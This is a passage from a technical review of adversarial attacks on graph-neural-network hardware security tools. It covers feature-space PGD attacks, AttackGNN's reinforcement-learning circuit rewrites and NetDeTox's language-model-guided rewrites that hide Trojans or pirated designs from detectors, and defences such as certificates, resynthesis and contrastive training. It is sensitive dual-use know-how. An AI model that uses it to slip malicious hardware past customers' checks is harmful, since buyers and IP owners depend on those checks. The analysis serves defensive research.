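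They also ran the test on other models, and no model did best throughout. TrojanSAINT's predictions flipped for 72% of gates, 45% of subgraphs and 93% of circuits. For HW2VEC, an older graph-learning tool for hardware, the figures were 46.5%, 6.45% and 79%. A buyer who wants to check whole circuits would learn little from a model's node-level result.

### Gradients from queries, and a radius of 20

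Karn and colleagues say that their method needs only queries, in which the user submits circuit graphs and reads the predictions. But PGD needs gradients, and computing those exactly requires the model's weights.

A customer without the model's weights can estimate the gradient. The simplest way, Ilyas and colleagues explain, is to increase one feature by a tiny amount, query the model again, and divide the change in the loss by the change in the feature. Estimating one gradient over $d$ features takes $d + 1$ queries. With 26 features and 40 steps, an attack takes 27 × 40 = 1,080 queries per gate, which is feasible. A circuit of 1,000 gates has 26,000 features, so 15 steps would take about 390,000 queries.

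*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimates the gradient with far fewer queries by measuring the loss along random directions instead of one feature at a time. Ilyas and colleagues later used the fact that gradients change little between steps and between neighbouring pixels. On an image classifier with 268,203 inputs, their successful attacks under the Euclidean limit needed 1,858 queries on average. PGD can therefore work through queries alone if the service returns scores as well as labels and accepts feature values that no parser would produce.

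It's less clear that Karn and colleagues obtained their gradients this way. They check their sensitivity measurements by comparing "analytically computed" values with estimates from small changes to the input, and an analytic gradient requires access to the model. At the node level, the two differ by only about 0.1%, which supports their claim and suggests that a customer who could only query the model could probably have reached a similar result. The difference is 40% for subgraphs and 30% for whole circuits.

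The robustness radius is harder to explain. Karn and colleagues define it as the smallest change that alters a prediction, and for node-level Trojan detection they report 20.0 for every gate. But PGD flipped 84% of predictions within $\varepsilon = 5$, so 20 cannot be the smallest change for those gates. (One caption describes $\varepsilon$ as the step used to estimate gradients, but they use 0.001 for that elsewhere, and the text treats $\varepsilon$ as the distance limit.) They write that the radius "saturates" at 20, so the search probably stopped there and returned 20 whenever it had found no flip. It must have been much worse than PGD at finding flips.

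Their other measurements allow a rough estimate of the true radius. Dividing the model's margin (the gap between its scores for the two classes) by the rate at which its output changes gives about 1.5 for clean gates and 6.1 for Trojan gates. These values fit the flip rates much better. A limit of 2 flipped 50.5% of the predictions, about what we would expect if nearly all the clean gates flipped and hardly any Trojan gates did. A limit of 12 is above both estimates, so it could flip every prediction.

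The 84% counts both Trojan gates that passed as clean and clean gates that were flagged as Trojans. After the attack, average precision was 0.121, average recall 0.160 and the average F1 score 0.138. With 100 gates of each kind, these averages are possible only if PGD changed the classification of every gate of one kind and 68 of the other. Judging by the margins, the clean gates were the ones that all changed. An attacker wants Trojan gates to pass as clean, and on this reading 68% of them did. The rest of the 84% consists of false alarms, which would only draw attention to the circuit.

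The radius is no more reliable for the other tasks. In gate-type recognition it averages between 0.012 and 0.032, yet about 69% of the predictions stayed the same under a limit of 5. At the graph level it is exactly 0, although 10 of the 14 circuits kept their labels. A buyer comparing models would do better to use the flip rates instead of the radius.

### Who could edit the features

Gohil and colleagues exclude feature edits from AttackGNN only because their attacker can't control the features directly. They accept that such edits don't change a circuit's function or break a design rule, since the circuit itself stays the same. The exclusion seems right when the attacker is a vendor selling a block to a customer who runs GNN4TJ.

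Feature edits are still useful for diagnosis. Testing an edited feature matrix takes one run of the model, whereas testing a rewritten circuit requires synthesis first, which can take several minutes for a large design, according to Gohil and colleagues. Developers can also use feature edits to find where a model is fragile. Karn and colleagues found that their node-level detector's output changed about four times as fast around Trojan gates as around clean ones, and they suggest adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked examples to the training data.

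In some arrangements, the attacker might control the feature file. The cloud service that Karn and colleagues built takes circuit graphs from its users, who normally want a correct answer and have no reason to cheat. But if a vendor refused to reveal its netlist before the sale, it might run the parser itself and send the customer's checking service only the graph and features. The vendor could then edit any of the numbers.

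Such a vendor wouldn't need PGD. It could remove the Trojan from a copy of the block, parse that copy, and send the resulting file, which the detector would correctly label clean. To prevent this, the customer would have to regenerate the file from the netlist it later receives, but that check would also expose edited features. Small edits help only if the customer checks the file loosely, for example by comparing gate counts or spot-checking a few rows. This threat model is real but narrow, and a paper that relies on it should describe the check that the edits are meant to pass.

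The strongest argument for feature-space research is that it can help a defender rule out attacks that use real circuits. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem implies that if no permitted change to the features fools a model, no real circuit whose feature changes are all permitted can fool it either. A failed attack doesn't show that every permitted change would fail, because a better attack might succeed, so the defender needs a proof that covers all of them.

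### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is such a proof. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks as giving upper bounds on a model's robustness and certificates as giving lower bounds.

The best-known certificate that works for any model comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn a classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an input, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, runs $f$ on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, then no change shorter than

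$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A small edit barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the majority if the majority is large enough.

Suppose a Trojan detector adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to a circuit's features and classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "Trojan" and 10% as "clean". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the certified radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. With one column per gate type (a one-hot encoding), changing a single gate from AND to NAND moves the input by about 1.41, as in the full adder, so the certificate does not cover that change.

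A certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers lowering a gate's fan-in from 2 to 1.7, but no real gate has a fan-in of 1.7. If all the features are one-hot types and whole-number counts, any two different feature matrices of the same size are at least 1 apart, so the certificate covers no real circuit except those with exactly the same features as the original. Real circuits can be closer together in tools that rescale their features or average them over a group of gates, so the meaning of a radius depends on the encoding.

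A larger radius requires either more consistent answers from the detector or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. To cover a single change of gate type at $\sigma = 0.5$, the detector would have to give the same answer for about 99.8% of the noisy copies. If the probabilities stayed at 90% and 10%, $\sigma$ would have to rise to about 1.1. The column for the gate's true type would then be higher than any particular wrong column only 74% of the time, compared with 92% at $\sigma = 0.5$. When Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifiers were right 67% of the time with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

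The guarantee applies only to $g$, so a company that certifies the smoothed detector but deploys the original has no guarantee. It also holds only with high probability, because the user must estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a finite number of noisy copies. A change longer than the radius may or may not alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any such change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer, but the detector may not be that classifier.

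A certificate for feature changes also assumes that the graph stays the same. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) note that attackers in graph learning can usually change the graph's structure, with or without changing the numerical features. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) certify robustness to edge changes. They consider Gaussian noise meaningless for data that can only be 0 or 1, so their noise randomly adds and deletes edges. For 49% of the test nodes in Cora, a standard benchmark graph, their smoothed model's prediction was correct and provably unaffected by up to 15 edge changes.

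Wang and colleagues' certificate holds the features fixed, while Cohen and colleagues' covers only changes to the features. A designer who replaces an AND gate with a NAND gate and an inverter changes the features and edges at once and adds a node. Neither certificate covers this change or most other rewrites that preserve the circuit's function.

The threat model used by Scholten and colleagues is somewhat closer to a hardware attacker because it also limits how many nodes the attacker controls. Their method adds noise to a random selection of rows, which does less damage to accuracy if the attacker can alter only a few. That limit might suit a rogue employee who can modify one part of a design, though rewiring that part can also change the connection counts of gates outside it. It does not suit a vendor, who controls every row. Scholten and colleagues describe certification for GNNs as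 still in its early stages, and a useful certificate for netlists would have to cover a set of actual circuit edits.

### Tools that read measurements

Some Trojan detectors work from physical measurements. A laboratory records a finished chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, known as side channels, and a classifier looks for the slight difference a Trojan makes. These quantities vary continuously, so a fractional value such as 1.7 is possible in itself. In 2024, researchers evaded published detectors of this kind more than half the time by altering the recorded features. Retraining on altered samples made the detectors considerably harder to evade and reduced their accuracy by less than 10%. Ghimire, Chen and colleagues use artificial training samples for the same purpose in *Adversarially Robust Hardware Trojan Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026).

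The likely attacker is a foundry, which can't edit the laboratory's recordings. It would have to build a chip whose power consumption follows the altered pattern closely enough to survive measurement noise and the normal variation between chips. *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace* (2024) addresses this harder problem. Without a circuit that produces the pattern, a feature-space result shows that the detector has a weakness, but not that a foundry can exploit it.

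Researchers have carried out both steps against malware detectors that read a processor's performance counters, which are registers that count events such as cache misses (when data isn't in the processor's fast memory) and branch misses (when the processor guesses wrongly which instruction comes next). The malware is ordinary software, and a classifier tries to recognise it from its pattern of counts. In *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors*, Pudukotai Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues (2019) first worked out which counts would fool the classifier and then wrote code to produce them.

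They assumed that the attacker can't see inside the detector but can submit programs to it and see how it classifies them. They submitted about 12,000 harmless and 12,000 malicious programs, recorded the classifications, and trained a neural network to reproduce them. They then took one gradient step on this network to find target values for its 16 inputs. Because a program can't cause a negative number of cache misses, they set a lower bound on the targets.

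To reach the target counts, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues wrote a harmless program that runs in a separate thread alongside the malware. It fills an array and flushes it from the cache, which forces cache misses when the processor needs the data again. Flushing 100,000 elements caused about 73,000 misses, and flushing 500,000 caused about 287,000. The program also uses loops and comparisons to cause branch misses. The researchers fitted a linear formula relating array and loop sizes to the number of misses, and used it to choose the sizes. The counts came within 3% of the targets on average. Where a target was lower than the malware's own count, they added delays to spread the events out.

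The attack reduced accuracy from 82.76% to 18.04% on the substitute, which served as a stand-in for the real detector. The same attack reduced accuracy to 5.10% on a different type of detector, logistic regression, so it doesn't depend on an exact copy. The attack also made harmless programs look malicious, and accuracy counts these errors as well as missed malware. Someone who only wants to hide malware would care more about recall, which fell from 83% to 18%, assuming that it measures the share of malware caught.

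The attack works because the attacker can control each kind of event separately, while the detector measures only the combined total. A detector that counted each thread separately might not be fooled. An attacker modifying a netlist lacks such separate controls, because changing one gate also affects other features. The attacker can therefore compute an ideal feature matrix but have no way to build a netlist that matches it.

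*HMD-Hardener*, a follow-up by Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues, reports a fall from 82% to 18.1% under a similar attack and a recovery to 81.2% after adversarial training. That recovery may not last if an attacker builds a copy of the retrained detector and uses it to compute new targets. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that were supported only by experiments. *Obfuscation-Resistant Hardware Malware Detection*, by He, Fernandes and Sayadi, still describes these detectors as open to manipulation, in this case by malware that changes its counts by rearranging its own code.

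Processors can monitor only a few kinds of event at once, which *Robust Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection* identifies as a source of blind spots. It recommends using several sets of events as well as several models. An attacker would then have to reach target counts for all of those events simultaneously, including some that the attacker's cache and branch code changes by accident.

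## Attacks that rewrite the circuit and keep its function

An attacker who can't build a netlist to match a chosen feature matrix can instead start from the circuit, make changes that are certain to preserve its function, and check whether the tool gives the wrong answer. Software for making such changes already exists, because synthesis routinely replaces gates with equivalent ones.

### Why graph attacks break circuits

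Attacks on GNNs in other fields add or delete edges, insert nodes or edit features. Adding a single wire to a netlist usually breaks the circuit, a problem that doesn't arise when adding a friendship to a social network.

In the five-gate full adder, an added edge from g3 to g2 would carry *a* AND *b* to the XOR gate that computes the sum, but both inputs of g2 already have a wire. Connecting the new wire to either input would give that input two drivers, which breaks the design rules. The attacker could swap g2 for a three-input XOR gate, but the sum would then be wrong whenever *a* and *b* are both 1.

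The adder has four edges between its five gates, which leaves sixteen places for a new one. Five of these new edges would create a loop, feeding a gate's output back into its own input. The other eleven would make the sum or the carry wrong for some input values, even if the receiving gate gained an extra input for the wire. Deleting an edge leaves a gate input with nothing driving it.

A legitimate change therefore has to alter several gates and wires together and leave the circuit equivalent to the original. An equivalence checker can verify this by feeding the same inputs to both circuits and comparing each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate. It then uses a solver to search for an input that makes any of those XOR gates output 1. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Circuits with registers have to be compared over time, so *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with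 LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) requires the two circuits to give identical outputs in every cycle after a reset, whatever the inputs. A rewrite that meets this condition also keeps any Trojan that acts through the outputs, because the trigger and payload are part of the circuit's function.

### The full adder in nine NAND gates

Nine NAND gates can do the work of the adder's two XOR, two AND and one OR gates.

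| Gate | Inputs | Output | Connections out | Distance to output | Outputs 1 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | a, b | NOT (a AND b) | 3 | 2 | 6 of 8 inputs |
| n2 | a, n1 | NOT (a AND NOT b) | 1 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| n3 | b, n1 | NOT (b AND NOT a) | 1 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| n4 | n2, n3 | a XOR b | 2 | 3 | 4 of 8 |
| n5 | n4, c | NOT (n4 AND c) | 3 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| n6 | n4, n5 | NOT (n4 AND NOT c) | 1 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
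| n7 | c, n5 | NOT (c AND NOT n4) | 1 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| n8 | n6, n7 | the sum | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| n9 | n1, n5 | the carry | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 |

The new version has the same truth table. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, n8 gives a sum of 0 and n9 a carry of 1. But it shares no gate type with the original, and it has twelve wires between gates instead of four. The rewrite therefore removes most of the features used by a model that recognises an adder by its XOR gates and their neighbours.

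Even simple, random rewrites can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, Zhao and Shamsi (2022) trained a GNN on 2,590 randomly generated circuits to label each gate with the operation it belonged to, such as addition or comparison. Without querying the model or searching for harmful rewrites, they picked gates at random and applied simple rules, such as replacing an AND gate with a NOR gate and two inverters. With the features used in GNN-RE, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% when they rewrote a tenth of the gates, and to 42% when they rewrote nine tenths.

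### How AttackGNN searches

AttackGNN, by Gohil and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to search for circuit rewrites. A program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually adjusts its choices. Each action is an instruction to a synthesis tool, which is designed to preserve the circuit's function.

The first version of the agent chose among seven transformations in ABC, an open-source synthesis tool. It failed on most circuits because the transformations often left the structure much the same. The final version instead chooses among ten sets of gates that the synthesis tool may use, all of which include inverters and buffers.

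| Gates allowed | Two-input gates only, with XOR/XNOR | Any width, with XOR/XNOR | Two-input gates only, no XOR/XNOR | Any width, no XOR/XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NAND and NOR | a1 | a2 | – | – |
| NAND and NOR | a5 | a6 | a3 | a4 |
| AND and OR | a7 | a8 | a9 | a10 |

Under a3, for instance, the tool would have to turn the five-gate adder into something like the nine-NAND version. Any synthesis tool can follow these instructions, whereas the original seven transformations were specific to ABC.

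The agent's input is thirteen numbers, the counts of the circuit's inputs, outputs, gates, wires and gates of each type. At each step it picks one of the ten selections or leaves the circuit alone. If the synthesis tool is ABC, three fixed transformations follow. After the last step of an episode, the target model scores the finished circuit and the agent receives its reward.

Gohil and colleagues first gave a reward after every step, but each reward takes at least a few seconds to compute. Giving one only at the end of each episode raised the training speed from 18 to 68 steps a minute and the share of successful episodes against GNN4IP from 77% to 89%.

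One agent learns to attack four tools: GNN4IP, TrojanSAINT, GNN-RE and OMLA. Each episode starts with a random target and a random circuit, and a code in the agent's input identifies the target. For GNN4IP, the reward is 1 if the model answers "not pirated" and 0 otherwise. For TrojanSAINT it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}$$

where TPR is the share of Trojan gates that the model catches and TNR is the share of clean gates that it labels correctly. Training against all four tools took less than 12 hours on 16 processor cores.

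The search is much larger against GNN4IP than against TrojanSAINT. Episodes against GNN4IP have five steps, so there are 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences of choices. Episodes against TrojanSAINT use a commercial tool, Synopsys Design Compiler, because ABC doesn't preserve the gate names needed for labelling. They have only one step, with ten possible rewrites of each circuit, so an attacker could try them all without machine learning.

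### The 100% success rate

Gohil and colleagues report a success rate of 100% against every tool. They count a circuit as a success if at least one rewritten version fools the model at any point during the agent's training. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one rewritten circuit that works and can query the tool freely. It doesn't show how often a trained agent would succeed on its first attempt at a new circuit. The closest figure is for GNN4IP, where 89% of training episodes succeeded.

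An attack on GNN4IP succeeds if the original circuit and its rewritten copy get a similarity score below 0. The agent achieved this for all 31 test circuits, usually by a wide margin. GNN4IP had been trained on these circuits, which Gohil and colleagues think makes the test harder for the attacker. But all 31 are variants of three small benchmark designs (ten of c432, nine of c499 and twelve of c880), so this is closer to a test on three designs than on 31.

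*NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the weakness on the same circuits. In this attack, a reinforcement-learning agent proposes gates, and a language model selects which of them to rewrite, which gate types to use, and how much of the surrounding logic to include. The system rejects any rewrite that changes the function. Across six language models and 31 circuits, the attack brought the score to 0 or below in 168 of 186 combinations, sometimes without increasing area. An attacker therefore doesn't need to rewrite the whole netlist, but the result still covers only three designs.

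The TrojanSAINT test used 16 infected circuits built on five host designs. Seven of the circuits used the same serial-port controller. The attack succeeds if the average of the true positive rate and true negative rate falls below 0.5. This threshold poorly matches what a vendor wants, as some hypothetical outcomes show.

| Outcome for the rewritten circuit | Trojan gates caught | Clean gates passed | Average | Counts as success? |
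|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan completely hidden, no false alarms | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | No |
| Trojan almost hidden, some false alarms | 5% | 85% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Trojan mostly found, among many false alarms | 90% | 5% | 0.475 | Yes |

The perfect result for the vendor just misses the threshold, while the third row meets it even though the tool found most of the Trojan. So many false alarms would make the tool useless for locating a Trojan, but the customer would be unlikely to conclude that the block was clean. Gohil and colleagues report only the average, so their results don't show how often the Trojan gates themselves escaped detection.

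They also designed a Trojan for an AES encryption circuit and produced ten rewritten versions on which TrojanSAINT scored 50% or lower. If they used a single step here too, all ten recipes worked, including a2, which allows all the gate types and is close to an ordinary synthesis run. TrojanSAINT may therefore have already done badly on the circuit before the attack, for which they report no score. The Trojan is also harmless in practice, because it counts encryptions and leaks the key only after 2¹²⁸ of them, which would take about 10²² years at a billion a second. A shorter counter would make it dangerous but would also change the circuit that the detector examines.

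Detectors of this kind can miss Trojans even when no attacker has searched for a rewrite that evades them. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) placed Trojan-like patterns in rarely active parts of industrial-scale netlists, and representative graph-learning models failed to detect them. An evasion study therefore needs to report the detector's score on the infected circuit both before and after rewriting.

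Gohil and colleagues ran the published GNN4TJ model on 19 infected and 15 clean circuits, and it labelled all 34 as infected, including nine clean circuits from its training set. They decided not to attack it because no rewrite was likely to make it label a circuit as clean, but their summary table still lists a 100% success rate for AttackGNN against it. GNN4TJ may be useless to a customer, but a vendor can't get an infected block past it if it rejects everything.

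In the largest piracy test, Gohil and colleagues rewrote a MIPS processor and compared the results with Google's Ibex processor, then rewrote Ibex and compared the results with the MIPS processor. GNN4IP labelled more than 100 rewritten versions as pirated in each direction, although the two designs are unrelated. Someone who wanted to frame a competitor or discredit the tool might aim for such false alarms. A pirate wants the tool to miss a real copy, and the experiment doesn't show that a thief could disguise a stolen processor.

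### Checking for equivalence directly

AttackGNN's circuits are realistic because every rewritten copy is functionally equivalent to the original, but this equivalence also gives an IP owner a way to catch them. An owner who has both netlists could compare them with an equivalence checker, which works regardless of structure, without using GNN4IP. For circuits as small as c432, the check should be quick.

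Zhao and Shamsi point out that the computation formal methods require can grow very fast with circuit size. The owner also has to work out which inputs and outputs of the two circuits correspond. A pirate could defeat an equivalence check by inverting one output or adding a minor feature, because the copy would no longer be equivalent. Learned piracy detectors are most useful for copies that are partial or slightly altered, and AttackGNN's threat model excludes the altered ones. A buyer looking for Trojans has no clean version to compare with.

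### Resynthesis before inspection

A defender can run synthesis on every netlist, with the same gate types and settings, before passing it to the model. This would completely defeat rewriting attacks if synthesis produced the same netlist for all equivalent circuits.

A common standard form is the And-Inverter Graph (AIG), in which every gate is a two-input AND and inversions are marks on the wires. Converting a circuit to an AIG completely undoes some rewrites. An AND gate and a NOR gate with inverted inputs become the same AND node, so Zhao and Shamsi's rule for swapping them would have no effect.

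The full adder shows why conversion isn't always enough. With the smallest form of XOR, the five-gate version becomes seven AND nodes, while the nine-NAND version becomes nine. An optimiser would probably remove the two extra nodes in a circuit this small. In a large one, it makes local improvements until it finds no more, so the result depends on the starting circuit. Some forms, such as truth tables, are identical for all equivalent circuits, but they can be enormous. The truth table for a block with 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴ rows.

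Neither Gohil and colleagues nor the NetDeTox team tested this defence. It would probably weaken their existing circuits, particularly those from the one-step attack on TrojanSAINT, because the defender's choice of gates would replace the attacker's. But a fair test has to include an attacker who knows the defender's settings, since that attacker can run the same synthesis and keep only the rewrites that still work afterwards. In AttackGNN, this would take one extra operation before the target model scores the circuit.

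Some indirect evidence comes from a 2025 contest organised by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Teams had to find Trojans in synthesised netlists. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) describe a language-model classifier they built that first converts the more complex gates to AND, OR and NOT. On the 40 infected test netlists, it caught 83% of the Trojan gates, but only 20% of the gates it flagged belonged to the Trojan. They attribute this result partly to the small training set of 30 netlists, which standardising the gate types did not make up for.

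Hand-written rules did much better in the same study, with an average F1 score of 0.957 against the classifier's 0.254. The rules match patterns that survive ordinary synthesis, such as long chains of registers. These patterns might not survive deliberate rewriting. For example, one rule matches a NOR gate that feeds exactly two OR gates, and four of AttackGNN's ten gate selections would leave no NOR gates in the circuit. Some rules identify groups of related wires by their names, which an attacker could change.

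Resynthesis is less useful for a tool that reads RTL, because it destroys the names and control flow the tool relies on. In *TrojanWhisper*, Badawy (2024) tested language models on altered RTL instead. GPT-4o's recall fell from 100% to 85.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro still found every Trojan but located them less accurately. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Training on equivalent circuits

Another defence is to train the model on many equivalent versions of each circuit, so that it learns to ignore the differences. Zhao and Shamsi got their best accuracy by training on original and rewritten circuits together. Models that used only gate types still did worse as the amount of rewriting increased. When Zhao and Shamsi trained and tested at a single level of rewriting, circuits with about half their gates rewritten were the hardest, perhaps because mixing old and new patterns makes a circuit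 more irregular. Their test circuits came from the same rewriting rules as the training circuits, so the results don't show how accurate the models would be against an attacker who uses other rules.

Contrastive training pursues the same aim more directly. *TRACE* (2025) pairs each circuit with an equivalent rewrite and treats the other circuits in the batch as different. Its loss function, InfoNCE, is usually written as

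$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(z, z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z, z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{z^-} e^{s(z, z^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the model's vectors for the circuit, its rewrite and a different circuit. The function $s$ measures similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss is small when the circuit is much closer to its rewrite than to other circuits, as piracy detection requires.

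The two circuits in each training pair must be logically equivalent. Graph learning methods often create a second version of a graph by hiding some of its nodes, but *Circuit Representation Learning with Masked Gate Modeling and Verilog-AIG Alignment* (2025) points out that hiding gates in a circuit destroys this equivalence. Its method hides the gates' internal vectors instead, which leaves the circuit intact.

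For a Trojan detector, the clean version of the host design should be among the different circuits. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the host and ignore the Trojan. TrustHub contains several infected versions of the same host, and *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) notes that holding out one netlist for testing may leave another version in the training set. To test this defence properly, researchers would have to hold out whole host families and some of the rewriting methods.

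Gohil and colleagues mention adversarial training as a possible countermeasure, but warn that it has shown limitations in other fields, including when applied to GNNs. They did not retrain any of the target models on AttackGNN's circuits.

### Features that depend on function

A model is harder to fool by rewriting the circuit if its input features describe what the gates compute. One such feature is signal probability, the chance that a wire carries a 1 when the circuit's inputs are random. In both versions of the adder, it is 0.5 for the sum and for the carry. Wires that compute the same function after the rewrite keep their signal probability, although the new gates have their own values.

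Exact signal probabilities are hard to compute for large circuits, so tools estimate them. Simulating many random inputs gives about the same estimate for equivalent circuits. A faster method works through the circuit gate by gate and treats each gate's inputs as independent. For the carry, this method gives 0.44 in the five-gate adder and 0.48 in the nine-NAND version. Both estimates are wrong because the inputs of the final gate share the signals *a* and *b*, and the size of the error depends on the circuit's structure. A rewrite can therefore change a functional feature if the tool estimates it with the faster method.

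Zhao and Shamsi added signal probability to GNN-RE's features and tested the models without showing them any rewritten circuits in training.

| Gates rewritten | Accuracy with GNN-RE's features | Accuracy with signal probability added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| 90% | 42.5% | 48.9% |

The feature recovered most of the loss from light rewriting but little of the loss from heavy rewriting, and it slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered circuits. Truth tables of small groups of gates performed poorly, perhaps because the groups appeared in an arbitrary order.

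More recent models try to learn function from the circuit itself. *Circuit-Aware SAT Solving* (2025) divides them into predictive models, such as the DeepGate family, and contrastive models. *CircuitGate* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models on 20 circuits before and after four standard synthesis procedures. It measures similarity with CKA, which is 1 if a model's vectors for matching gates keep the same arrangement after synthesis and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

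| Model | resyn2 | dc2 | rewrite | refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a general-purpose GNN | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepGate | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeepGate3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| CircuitGate | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

All the circuits were AIGs, so these differences remain even after conversion to a standard set of gates. The original DeepGate was designed to capture function, but its vectors changed more than those of GraphSAGE, which was not designed for circuits.

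CircuitGate was the most consistent. For each gate, it records which circuit inputs have a path to the gate and whether the gate's two incoming signals share any of those inputs. But an input can have a path to a gate without affecting it. If an attacker replaces a signal *x* with *x* AND (*x* OR *d*), the value is always *x*, although the gate now appears to depend on *d*. Resynthesis might remove this redundancy, so the two defences could work better together. Zhang and colleagues used fixed synthesis procedures instead of an attacker's search, and they didn't test a security tool.

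CircuitGate's results also suggest a problem for Trojan detection. On a large collection of open-source designs, it estimated how similar two gates' functions were with an average error of only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its F1 score for identifying gates with exactly the same function was 0.11. A Trojan whose trigger checks for one 32-bit value changes the output for about one input in four billion, so a model that measures approximate similarity would rate an infected output and a clean one as practically identical. The trigger wire is much easier to notice because its signal probability is about one in four billion. Functional features are therefore more promising for labelling individual gates than for classifying a whole design as infected or clean.

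Efe and colleagues avoid the approximation by using formal proof. They divide a netlist into pieces that each contain all the logic controlling a group of related registers. Language models rewrite each piece as readable RTL, and a formal tool either proves that the RTL is equivalent to the original piece or returns an input for which the two differ. A further proof covers the assembled design. They present this as a way for an attacker to understand a stolen netlist, but a buyer could use it to inspect a purchased block. RTL that is proven equivalent must still contain any Trojan that affects the outputs, even if its trigger is extremely rare.

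Rewriting the circuit did little to stop the method. Efe and colleagues altered three designs by resynthesising them, moving or duplicating registers, changing how the registers encode the circuit's state, and giving wires misleading names. Using a low-cost model, Claude Haiku 5.5, they still recovered compact RTL in 35 of 39 runs, about the same rate as for unaltered netlists. The method's proofs and its division of the netlist into pieces seem to matter. Given the whole netlist of another design at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, but in only 1 of 10 after the registers were re-encoded. The full method succeeded in all five runs on the re-encoded version.

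The three altered designs were small, with 43 to 882 gates, and nobody searched for rewrites that would defeat the method. The largest design that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it did so in only one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a design with 20,794 gates. A vendor could also make a block too large or irregular to recover, although a customer might reasonably treat that as a warning sign. Even after a recovery, a person or another tool has to read the RTL and recognise the Trojan.

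## How much change the attacker can afford

AttackGNN's rewrites preserve a circuit's function but can make the circuit larger and slower. A pirate who doubles a chip's area fits only about half as many chips on each wafer, and may lose more money than the theft saved. Extra gates can also make a Trojan easier to detect. A threat model therefore needs a limit on this overhead, the $B$ in the condition for a successful attack. An attack that works on most circuits when the area may double can fail on nearly all of them when the area may grow by only a tenth.

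### Counting gates, area or delay

Researchers measure overhead in different units, which can give conflicting results even for the full adder. A simple way to rewrite the adder is to replace each gate separately with an equivalent set of NAND gates. An XOR then takes four NANDs, an OR three and an AND two, so the five gates become fifteen. The nine-NAND version needs fewer because its parts share gates. In the table, an XOR counts as ten transistors, an AND or OR as six and a NAND as four.

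| Version of the adder | Gates | Transistors | Gates on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 38 | 3 |
| Nine NANDs | 9 | 36 | 6 |
| Each gate replaced separately | 15 | 60 | 7 |

The nine-NAND adder has 80% more gates than the original but slightly fewer transistors, and transistor count is the closer measure of area. Its longest path has twice as many gates, but the delay would less than double because a NAND is faster than an XOR. Power has to be estimated separately because it depends on how often each wire switches.

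A limit on the number of changed gates can also place no constraint on an attack. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes an attacker who hides Trojans inside standard cells, the ready-made transistor layouts for each type of gate. The attack adds a little area and power but leaves the netlist unchanged, so it counts as zero changed gates. None of the detectors in the study found these Trojans.

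Some attackers instead limit how much they change the design's data flow graph. In *TrojanGYM* (2026), a language model re-inserts a Trojan that a detector has caught, with instructions to avoid adding nodes and edges to the graph. This only loosely limits area, because a 32-bit multiplication is a single node in the graph but becomes thousands of gates after synthesis.

### Six extra gates

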